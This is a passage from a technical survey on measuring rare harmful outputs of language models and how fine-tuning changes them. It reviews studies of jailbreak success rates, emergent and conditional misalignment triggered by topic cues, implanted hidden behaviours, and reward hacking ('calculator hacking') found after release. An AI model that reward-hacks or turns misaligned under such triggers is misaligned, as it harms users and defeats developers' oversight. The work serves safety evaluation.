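Ten thousand plain samples can't confirm either figure. If none of them is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times the estimate for Phi-4. The main comparison also left out requests where plain sampling found no harm, so it tested the method only where the plain estimate was at least 1 in 10,000. The rate for Phi-4 may be 5 in a trillion, but the estimate would also be tiny if the steered model worded its harmful answers in ways Phi-4 never would and the sample included none of Phi-4's own harmful answers.

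The theory suggests that this kind of error is likely when there are too few samples. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule from the previous section, the sample size needed is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D=\sum_y g^*(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{g^*(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}.$$

They prove that the estimate is very likely to be too low with far fewer samples and usually accurate with far more. Both results assume that the logarithm of g\*/g doesn't vary too much between harmful outputs. The cross-entropy method minimises an estimate of the same D, so in effect it searches for the proposal that needs the fewest samples.

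Beh and colleagues prove that D equals log(1/s) plus a second divergence, between π's harmful outputs and g's. The threshold is therefore 1/s multiplied by a penalty for the mismatch between those outputs. A proposal with a small D must produce harm often. But D can still be large for a proposal that produces harm often if its harmful outputs differ from π's, so it would be a mistake to choose a model just because it misbehaves most.

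In the bell-curve example, the mismatch is σ²/2, so the threshold is 74 samples when σ = 2 and 900 when σ = 3. The table lists far larger numbers, 14,000 and 2 million, for a standard error of 20%. At σ = 3, an estimate from 900 samples would typically be only about half the true probability. With 125,000 samples, it would usually be within about 25% of the true probability. The standard error stays large until 2 million samples because an occasional set of samples includes one enormous weight, which makes the estimate far too high.

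### A kind of harm that the proposal misses

Assuming a bell curve is optimistic, because it implies that the proposal produces every kind of harm to some extent. Suppose instead that π produces two kinds of harm, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million. Steering raises the probability of the first to 10%, with equal weights, and leaves the second unchanged.

More than 99% of the time, a developer who draws 14,000 samples sees about 1,400 harmful responses, all of the first kind, and estimates p at 0.50 in a million, give or take 0.01. The true value is 1.0 in a million, far outside that margin. In the remaining 0.7% of cases, the second kind appears, usually once and with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 72 in a million. If a fine-tuning step then doubled the second kind of harm, nearly every developer using this proposal would see no change.

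Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold is misleading here too. It comes to about 2,200 samples, because D averages a small logarithm for the first kind with a large one for the second. Their full theorem does allow for such a wide spread, but the exact condition that Beh and colleagues give is easier to apply. By that condition, n has to be much larger than a million, because half of the old model's harmful outputs have a ratio g\*/g of one million.

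Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead checking the largest weight's average share of the total. If it is below, say, 1%, the sample is probably large enough. In our example, the largest share among the harmful responses is 0.07%, so the sample passes easily. They warn that the check can fail and give a counterexample with the same structure, in which half of the target's probability is on a single point that the proposal rarely samples.

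The developer can limit the weights by including π in the proposal. If half of the responses come from π itself, no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate is never worse than plain sampling with half as many responses. This holds only if the developer chooses between the two models once per response. Blending their probabilities at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, keeps every output possible, but an equal blend caps only each token's ratio at 2, so the weight of a 500-token response is capped only at 2^500. The second kind of harm does not appear in 14,000 samples with either method. To find it, the developer needs several proposals that misbehave in different ways, or a lucky guess about what to look for.

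### Alternatives to steering

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method that physicists use to study rare molecular events. The method cuts a finished text at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. If the new text scores higher on the property of interest, it replaces the old one; if it scores lower, it does so with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before, and the chain gradually settles on texts with unusual scores. Its long-run distribution is proportional to π times an exponential function of the score, so chains that weight the score more or less strongly can be combined and reweighted to recover probabilities under π.

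They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, using 100-token continuations of a single opening. The scores were a readability index and the log-probability of the text. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million plain samples, which used about as many tokens as the chains. The chains reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could measure, and gave much narrower intervals relative to the estimates. Some of the least readable stories were mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times.

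The researchers had no independent answer to compare with in those extremes. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly their own size, and they concluded that the order of magnitude was probably right. A harm judge would be harder to use than a readability score, which changes a little with every edit. If the judge gives nearly every text a zero, its scores don't show which edits bring a text closer to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a smoother substitute score that correlates with the harm.

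To address the lack of known answers, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, assembled more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. On events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, the Markov chain method never produced the event. Their method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a smooth proxy for the event as a guide, and restrains the copy's training when the importance weights become too uneven.

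For one family of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. That is impressive for 128 samples, but far too rough to compare two versions of a model by estimating each one separately. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, because repeating each estimate often enough to measure its error takes a lot of compute.

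*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds more harmful outputs without a proposal. It samples every token from the original model, but at intervals it copies prefixes that seem likely to lead to harm and drops some of the others. The copies share the weight of the prefixes they replace, so the total weight stays the same.

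In the earlier two-token example, about 10 of 10,000 responses begin with the dangerous token. Suppose the software turns these into 5,000 copies with a total weight of 0.001. About 1% of the copies, or 50, become harmful, and their total weight is 0.00001, which is the correct p. The relative error is about 35%, compared with 316% for plain sampling. Most of the remaining error comes from the first token, because the method can't copy a dangerous prefix until one has been sampled from π.

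Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the software groups the prefixes. They use the model's internal activations to decide which prefixes look promising. The same samples still give unbiased estimates if the developer later changes the definition of harm, but a proposal built for the old definition may miss outputs that are harmful only under the new one. Multiplying the final weights by π′/π − 1 should extend the method to estimating the change from a fine-tuning step.

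### A combined design

The outcome model from earlier sections turns out to be closely related to the ideal proposal. If q(s) is the chance that a response beginning with prefix s will be harmful, the ideal proposal picks the next token a with probability

$$g^*(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{q(s,a)}{q(s)}.$$

A perfect outcome model would therefore give a perfect proposal. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) builds on this idea by learning functions that steer each prefix towards its distribution in the ideal samples. Yang and colleagues point out that training these functions for a rare yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which the developer lacks.

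An imperfect proposal model can supply the harmful examples needed to train an outcome model. If a tenth of its responses are harmful, 14,000 responses will contain about 1,400 examples. Collecting as many by sampling directly from a model that produces one harmful response in a million would take about 1.4 billion responses.

A sensible design would draw a quarter of the responses from each of four models: π, π′, and an unsafe version of each. The developer would compute every response's probability under all four models and apply the difference weights above, using the average of the four probabilities as g, so that no weight can exceed 4 in size. If the step changes the probability of every harmful output in the same direction, the worst-case sample size is at most twice that of an even split between π and π′, even if the unsafe versions don't help. A cross-fitted outcome model, scaled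 by a suitable coefficient, would remove some of the remaining noise. A model that exaggerates the difference between π and π′ might be another candidate to sample from.

Fine-tuning that makes every harmful output 1.2 times as likely would raise a harmful-output rate of 1.0 per 100,000 to 1.2. If a tenth of the unsafe versions' responses are harmful and σ is 2, estimating this increase with a relative error of 20% takes about 27,000 responses, compared with 2.5 million when sampling from π alone.

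The judge's false alarms need more care than before. A harmful response has an average weight of about 1/5,000 under π and a harmless one about 1, so one false alarm counts as much as 5,000 real harms in the estimate of p. Reviewers therefore have to check every flagged response, but there are only about 1,400 and nearly all are truly harmful. Missed harms become easier to find. If the judge misses a tenth of the harmful responses, about one unflagged response in 200 is harmful, instead of one in a million. Reading a few thousand unflagged responses would give a fair idea of the miss rate, at least for the kinds of harm that the unsafe versions produce.

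Researchers have tested the parts of this design separately. Angell and colleagues checked steered proposals on models people use, at rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and Yang and colleagues went down to one in a billion on smaller models and simpler events. Jeunen tested the difference weights only in simulations with common outcomes. Re and colleagues added a learned outcome model to Dorman and colleagues' sampler, and trained it using each text's importance weight so that it predicted outcomes under the original model. Adding the outcome model reduced variance by 12%, as described earlier. No published study appears to have combined the parts or built a proposal for the difference between two versions of a model.

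## When the prompt is the rare thing

A proposal model makes harmful outputs more common, but it doesn't help when the harm comes from a few unusual prompts that the developer hasn't found. A fine-tuning step changes the model but not the prompts people send it, so every prompt has a likelihood ratio of one. Overlap over prompts is therefore perfect, but reweighting them leaves the estimate unchanged.

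Let r(x) be the chance that π gives a harmful response to prompt x, and r′(x) the same for π′. The change in harm is

$$p'-p=\sum_x D(x)\,\big[r'(x)-r(x)\big].$$

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, the step changes r by the same amount for each dangerous prompt, and the developer can compute r and r′ exactly for any prompt. A random sample of prompts still gives a noisy estimate, because the number of dangerous ones in it varies. As with harmful outputs, a relative error of 20% requires 25 dangerous prompts, or 2.5 million prompts in all, even though the output probabilities are known exactly.

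### Searching for dangerous prompts

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to the prompts themselves. They generated prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a small model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They computed the reference answers from about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

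Their more flexible proposal favours prompts that give the target token a high logit:

$$g(x)\propto D(x)\,e^{M(x)/T},$$

where M(x) is that logit and T controls how strongly the proposal favours it. A random walk that replaces one prompt token at a time produces samples from g. A simpler version adjusts each position separately, using the average effect of each token on the logit. The simpler version did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

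This is red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, with each prompt weighted by D(x)/g(x). Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator this way if the weights can be computed. They could compute theirs because they designed the prompt distributions. For real traffic, a developer would need a model of what users write, and errors in that model would distort the weights.

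But the same weights apply to both versions of the model, so an error that makes them all too large by the same factor cancels in the ratio p′/p.

### Estimating without finding an example

Sometimes an output's probability is easy to estimate even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the hashes as random gives a good estimate of each one's probability.

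The paper's main attempt to use this idea works with the model's activations just before it computes the logits. It splits each recorded activation into two parts, a component along a direction that favours the target token and the remainder. Combining every component with every remainder turns 65,000 recorded activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than both kinds of importance sampling.

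*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the recombination with multilevel splitting. The method scores each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. It keeps the activations with the highest scores, copies them, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed each threshold, so if a tenth pass each time, five levels correspond to a probability of 1 in 100,000.

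The best method depends on how we penalise errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\log\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

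Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With nearly symmetric penalties, splitting beat every method it was compared with on one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with the recombination method on two-layer models. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. The prompt searches often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero.

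Neither kind of penalty suits a comparison between two versions of a model. An estimator that is always three times too high would score badly, yet it would give the right ratio p′/p. Splitting might also give a roughly correct ratio despite its errors. Parulekar and Liu found that repeated runs for the same token varied little compared with the differences in error between tokens. If the error for a given token stays about the same after a small fine-tuning step, most of it would cancel in the ratio. They did not test this, and their models had at most four layers. Their method may also visit some activations that no text can produce.

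Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, applied splitting to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They imagined a population of users with a small share of attackers, and used the activations of a safety classifier to score how close each conversation was to a successful attack. To estimate the share of successful attacks, they multiplied the share of high-scoring conversations by the score's precision divided by its recall. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

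The correction factor comes from labelled examples, and a fine-tuning step can make it out of date. If successful attacks became 20% more common while recall fell from 60% to 50%, the share of high-scoring conversations could stay the same. A developer who kept using the old factor would then see no change in the estimated rate of successful attacks.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Finding dangerous prompts may be unnecessary if the risks of ordinary test prompts follow a predictable pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's chance of harm into a score,

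$$\psi(x)=-\log\big(-\log r(x)\big),$$

which rises with r. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a score z is then roughly a straight line, az + b, where a is negative. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds, and converting back gives its chance of harm:

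$$z_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-z_n}}.$$

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. As a simplified example with two points, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a chance of harm above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above 1 in 100,000. The line predicts that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds about 7 in 100,000, and one in 100,000 exceeds about 34 in 100,000.

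Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured risk as the probability of one harmful sentence instead of judging whole responses. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Some of the main method's errors were very large, so its average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50.

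Because p averages over all prompts, a forecast of the worst prompt's risk does not estimate it. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across many prompts, which is closer to p. Their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

### The same request in other words

Even a precise estimate for one prompt may reveal little about similar ones. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without any jailbreak tricks, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to every version. The meaning stayed about the same, but the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimates were:

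| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 in a million | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference between wordings, but plain sampling confirmed that the difference was real. With 100 sampled answers per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the 100 requests in their original wording and 31% in their worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 11% to 61%.

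The researchers then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a chance of harm no higher than τ, the probability that n new prompts include at least one with a chance above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of prompts are above τ, the probability that 100 new prompts include at least one of them is 63%. The predictions matched the held-out prompts well.

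This was an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests. A random 30% of the rewordings went into the evaluation set, so almost every request would have had some of its 25 versions there, and the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of the same requests. The method also uses only risks that appear in the evaluation set, so it can't estimate from about 2,300 prompts how dangerous the worst one in 100,000 is.

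### Two rough estimates and a small change

An estimate within a factor of ten gives the order of magnitude, but two such estimates reveal almost nothing about a 20% change.

Suppose each estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the two estimates is within a factor of about 26 of the true ratio 95% of the time. If harm really rose by 20%, the estimated change could easily be anything from a 22-fold fall to a 31-fold rise. Detecting the rise with the usual 80% power would take about 650 independent pairs of estimates, and averaging them would work only if neither method had a bias of its own.

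Using the same test prompts for both versions can make the errors in their forecasts strongly correlated. In the simplified Gumbel example, suppose the step makes harm 1.2 times as likely for every test prompt. Refitting the line to the same prompts raises the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 by a factor of 1.18. The forecast might be ten times too high or too low, but most of that error affects both versions and cancels in the ratio. The error would not cancel this way if π′ were tested on a fresh set of prompts.

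### Scoring both versions on the same prompts

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a comparison of two models into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the answers. Asking both models the same questions removes the data noise they share, and averaging several answers per question reduces the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using the same questions lowers the smallest significant difference from about 11 percentage points to 8, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

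For a rare harm, the benefit depends on how concentrated the risk is. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, and the step raises the chance of harm on such prompts from 50% to 60%. Overall harm then rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per 100,000. Detecting this takes:

| Comparison | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each version, one response each | 86 million per version |
| Same prompts, one response from each version | 39 million |
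| Same prompts, 100 responses from each version | 1.2 million |
| Same prompts, exact chances of harm | 780,000 |

If each version gives one response per prompt, using the same prompts for both versions removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the chance of harm on the dangerous prompts, which is about half here. If every prompt had the same tiny risk instead, the share would be about one in 100,000, too small to matter in practice.

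The third row looks better than it is, because sampling 100 responses from each version to each of 1.2 million prompts requires more than 230 million responses. Repeated sampling saves work only if the developer can identify the prompts that need it. A prompt search can supply those prompts and their weights.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving both models the same random numbers as well as the same prompts. If the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token, they pick the same token. Sharing random numbers reduces the variance of the difference between the two outcomes by twice their covariance. On standard benchmarks, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The paper also proves that it reduces the variance for one-token answers if the models are similar enough.

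In the best case, every response that was harmful before the step stays harmful, and the only differences are newly harmful responses. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000 would then take about 4 million responses per version instead of 43 million. The reduction is smaller for long responses. If the two versions pick different tokens 0.1% of the time, 39% of 500-token responses diverge at some point, and the shared random numbers help much less after that.

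OpenAI has tested prompt replay on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a candidate model rewrite the latest reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies to predict the rate after release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For smaller changes, which would include a 20% rise, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than a no-change forecast in only three of nine categories.

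Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real product, for example in how tools behaved. A developer could replay the old model in the same environment and compare the two replays. This would cancel any distortion that affects both versions equally, but not one that affects only a behaviour the new model has learned.

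### Prompts that become dangerous

Using the same prompts also fails if the fine-tuning step makes the model misaligned on prompts outside the test set. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to food. But when a message about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

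A comparison on the standard questions would have found no harmful answers before or after fine-tuning, however many answers the developer sampled. The fine-tuning was a full run on deliberately harmful data, so a small step should have a weaker effect, but that could still matter when a model answers many messages. If one message in 10,000 mentions the sea and 5% of the replies to those messages become harmful, a random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten such messages and produce an average of 0.5 harmful replies to them.

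The best proposal for finding such prompts is proportional to D(x)|r′(x) − r(x)|, by the same rule as for outputs. The developer doesn't know r′ − r, but does know what the step trained the model on. Dubiński and colleagues found their triggers by making ordinary questions resemble the training data. In another experiment, where the harmful data was insecure code, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string was enough to trigger harmful outputs.

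A developer could also compare the two models' next-token probabilities on replies to a large pool of ordinary prompts, and select the prompts where they differ most. This needs no judge and no harmful reply, because a growing tendency to begin a harmful answer changes the probabilities even when the sampled reply is harmless. Many of the largest shifts would be changes of style, so the developer would still have to sample and judge new replies to the selected prompts. The search would also miss any trigger that doesn't appear in the pool.

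## From the derivative to a real training step

A marginal effect is the slope of the harm probability at the current model. A single update moves the model a finite distance from that point, and a training run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, each in a new direction. How well the slope predicts the change in a rare harm's probability depends on how far the model moves before the developer measures again.

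### Measuring at every checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during a run. Estimating the marginal effect afresh at each checkpoint recovers most of what the dropped cross terms leave out. Take the two-token harm from earlier, with a probability of 1 per 100,000, and suppose that training raises both token probabilities by the same factor at every stage. At each checkpoint, the developer samples from the current model, estimates the token-swap effect of moving to the next one, and adds up the results. We calculated these totals per 100,000 responses:

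| Number of stages | Both probabilities double | Both rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +18 |
| 2 | +2.5 | +48 |
| 10 | +2.9 | +88 |
| 100 | +2.99 | +98 |
| True change | +3 | +99 |

Using more stages doesn't require more harmful outputs in this example. If every harmful output has the same weight, the relative error of the total depends on the number of harmful outputs across all stages, so 25 still give an error of 20%. But biases accumulate across stages, including those from numerical mismatches between the sampling and training software.

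A slope measured once, at the start of the run, is much less useful. It contains no information about the direction of later updates.

### Exaggerating an update

One way to look ahead is to exaggerate what training has done so far. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an AI interpretability company, describes a way to do this with the logits from before and after training:

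$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{logits}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}}-\text{logits}_{\text{before}}).$$

The software samples every token from these logits, which lie on the straight line from π's logits to π′'s, extended beyond π′. At temperature 1, each token's probability is proportional to π′(π′/π)^α. Suppose an update doubles the probability of a dangerous first token from 1 to 2 in a million and barely changes the others. With α = 20, the token's weight relative to the other tokens grows by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, and the amplified model samples it 68% of the time.

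Goodfire tested the method on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning, using one mildly harmful request:

| Share of the run completed | Ordinary sampling | Amplified, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 in 50,000 comply | |
| 5% | 0 in 50,000 comply | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | |

Amplification revealed the new behaviour after a twentieth of the run, when ordinary sampling still found nothing.

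The ordinary samples also show that an early slope can be misleading. The rates at 30% and 100% are roughly proportional to the amount of training. If that had held from the start, the rate at 5% would have been about 1 in 2,000, and 50,000 samples would have contained about 25 compliant answers. Finding none implies that the early rise was at least eight times smaller. Truncation could explain some of the shortfall, because Goodfire used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7. A token that leads to compliance may have become steadily more likely while top-p sampling still excluded it.

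*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this explanation. It tested 56 models with deliberately implanted behaviours and found that amplifying the logit difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference model exposed relevant tokens that were below the sampling threshold in normal generation.

In another experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. With 5% bad advice, about 1 in 10,000 answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. The judge labelled some seemingly harmless answers as harmful, such as advice to try building a friendship with the husband first, so amplification may also have increased false alarms.

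Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are. The OLMo result shows why the amplified rate is hard to interpret. Setting α = 20 moves the logits 21 times as far as the first 5% of the run did. If the logits had kept moving in a straight line at a constant speed, they would have gone that far after 105% of the run, yet the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one. The amplified rate also depends on the choice of α.

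### Turning detection into measurement

Reweighting can remove this dependence on α. The amplified model is a proposal g with known token probabilities, and it exaggerates exactly the difference the developer wants to measure. If R is the likelihood ratio π′/π of a whole response, the weight for estimating p′ is

$$\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}=\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{R(y)^{\alpha}},\qquad Z_t=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid S_t)\left(\frac{\pi'(a\mid S_t)}{\pi(a\mid S_t)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

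In the example where a dangerous token's probability doubles from 1 to 2 in a million, 1,000 amplified samples contain about 677 harmful responses if every response starting with that token is harmful. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.00000295, which gives the correct p′ of 2 in a million with an error of about 2%. Weighting the same samples by (π′ − π)/g estimates the increase equally well.

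Longer responses are harder because α also multiplies the differences in log R between them. Suppose 1 in 25 amplified responses is harmful, as for OLMo, and log R varies between these responses with a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 20, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 2, and estimating p′ to within 20% takes 34,000 samples. If the standard deviation of log R is 0.2, which for 500 tokens means a random variation of less than 1% per token, the same precision takes more than 5 billion samples.

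Amplifying only the first 25 tokens and letting π′ write the rest would reduce the 5 billion to about 1,400, provided that 1 response in 25 was still harmful. This is plausible if training mostly changes how a response begins. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Next-token probabilities were nearly identical to the original model's at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in another. On average, the differences were largest near the start of the response. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed the probabilities at many more positions.

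These figures describe common tokens. If a single token caused the rise from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 in the earlier example, the paper's divergence measure would change by only about 0.0000035, far below its 0.01 cutoff for low divergence.

To reweight the samples, the developer would have to sample without Goodfire's truncation. Amplification also favours outputs that training made more likely, so it tends to miss harms that training removed. Amplifying the difference in the opposite direction, starting from the old model, would produce more of those harms. A mixture of π, π′ and both amplified models would cover increases and decreases while keeping the weights bounded.

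### Gradual change that looks abrupt

Some harmful behaviour seems to appear suddenly during training. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. A study by Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a matching change in the direction of the weight updates.

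Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. The model did become misaligned, but no internal signal reliably marked when this happened. A spike in the direction of the updates around step 200 didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and it disappeared in later phases of training. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

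Rao and colleagues tested every 25th checkpoint with eight questions and 50 answers to each. With 400 answers, even a perfectly smooth rise can look like a jump. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers grows tenfold every 50 steps:

| Step | True rate | Expected number in 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 |
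| 200 | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| 250 | 1 in 10 | 40 |

A graph of the observed rate would stay near zero for 150 steps and then rise sharply. A good rare-event estimator could reveal the growth much earlier. But the rate at step 0 is rising by 4.6% per step, and extending that slope in a straight line predicts about 12 per million at step 250, when the true rate is 100,000 per million. Assuming constant percentage growth would give the right answer here, but a developer who has seen only the first few steps can't know that the percentage growth will stay constant.

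*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is the largest study of when alignment declines during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and tested about eight checkpoints from each open model's run. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment scores barely changed until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. The model had learned 93% of the task by step 8. Across the runs that became misaligned, models had also learned 93% of the task on average at the last checkpoint without a significant decline in alignment. When models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, which is closer in meaning to the test questions, the decline came much earlier, when they had learned about 39% of the task.

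These "safe" checkpoints had no statistically significant drop in average score, but this is a weak test for rare harms. If one completion in 1,000 fell from a perfect 10 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.01 points, compared with a drop of about 3 points by the end of the DeepSeek run.

Their GPT-4o experiment gives better evidence that harm isn't proportional to the size of the training step. Reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment but preserved 97.7% of the task performance. If both had responded linearly, they would have fallen by the same proportion. Longer training can also undo an early result. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining selected internal features during fine-tuning robustly prevented misalignment over one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned with further training.

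### How far apart checkpoints are

A developer who wants to reweight samples from one checkpoint to the next needs the two to be close. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured the distance between many pairs of models using 10,000 fixed texts. We converted their results to a 500-token response, assuming four bytes per token:

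| Comparison | Bits per byte | Bits per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.01–0.05 | 20–100 |
| 1,000 steps apart, early in pretraining | 0.05–0.1 | 100–200 |
| Same recipe, different random seeds | about 0.1 | about 200 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 800 |

By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a divergence of 20 bits requires about 2²⁰, or a million, samples to estimate even an ordinary average by reweighting whole responses. At 800 bits, the required number of samples has more than 240 digits. Reweighting from the original model to the end of a typical fine-tuning run is therefore infeasible without intermediate checkpoints, at least for long responses.

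A random variation of 4.5% per token, which is still manageable, corresponds to about 0.0004 bits per byte, less than a twentieth of the smallest divergence in the table. It is unclear how many training steps would keep the divergence that small. Kishino and colleagues found that late in pretraining, divergence grew with only about the 0.2 power of the number of steps between checkpoints, so checkpoints twice as far apart differed by about 15% more. If this pattern continued below 1,000 steps, saving checkpoints more often would help little. Their public checkpoints were too far apart to test this, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

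A developer can check whether consecutive checkpoints are too far apart even for ordinary text by sampling a few thousand responses from one and computing their probabilities under the next. This check won't reveal poor overlap on harmful outputs.

### This update and this kind of training

Comparing π and π′ measures the effect of one particular update. Training again with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the examples, so it produces a different π′ and possibly a different change in harm.

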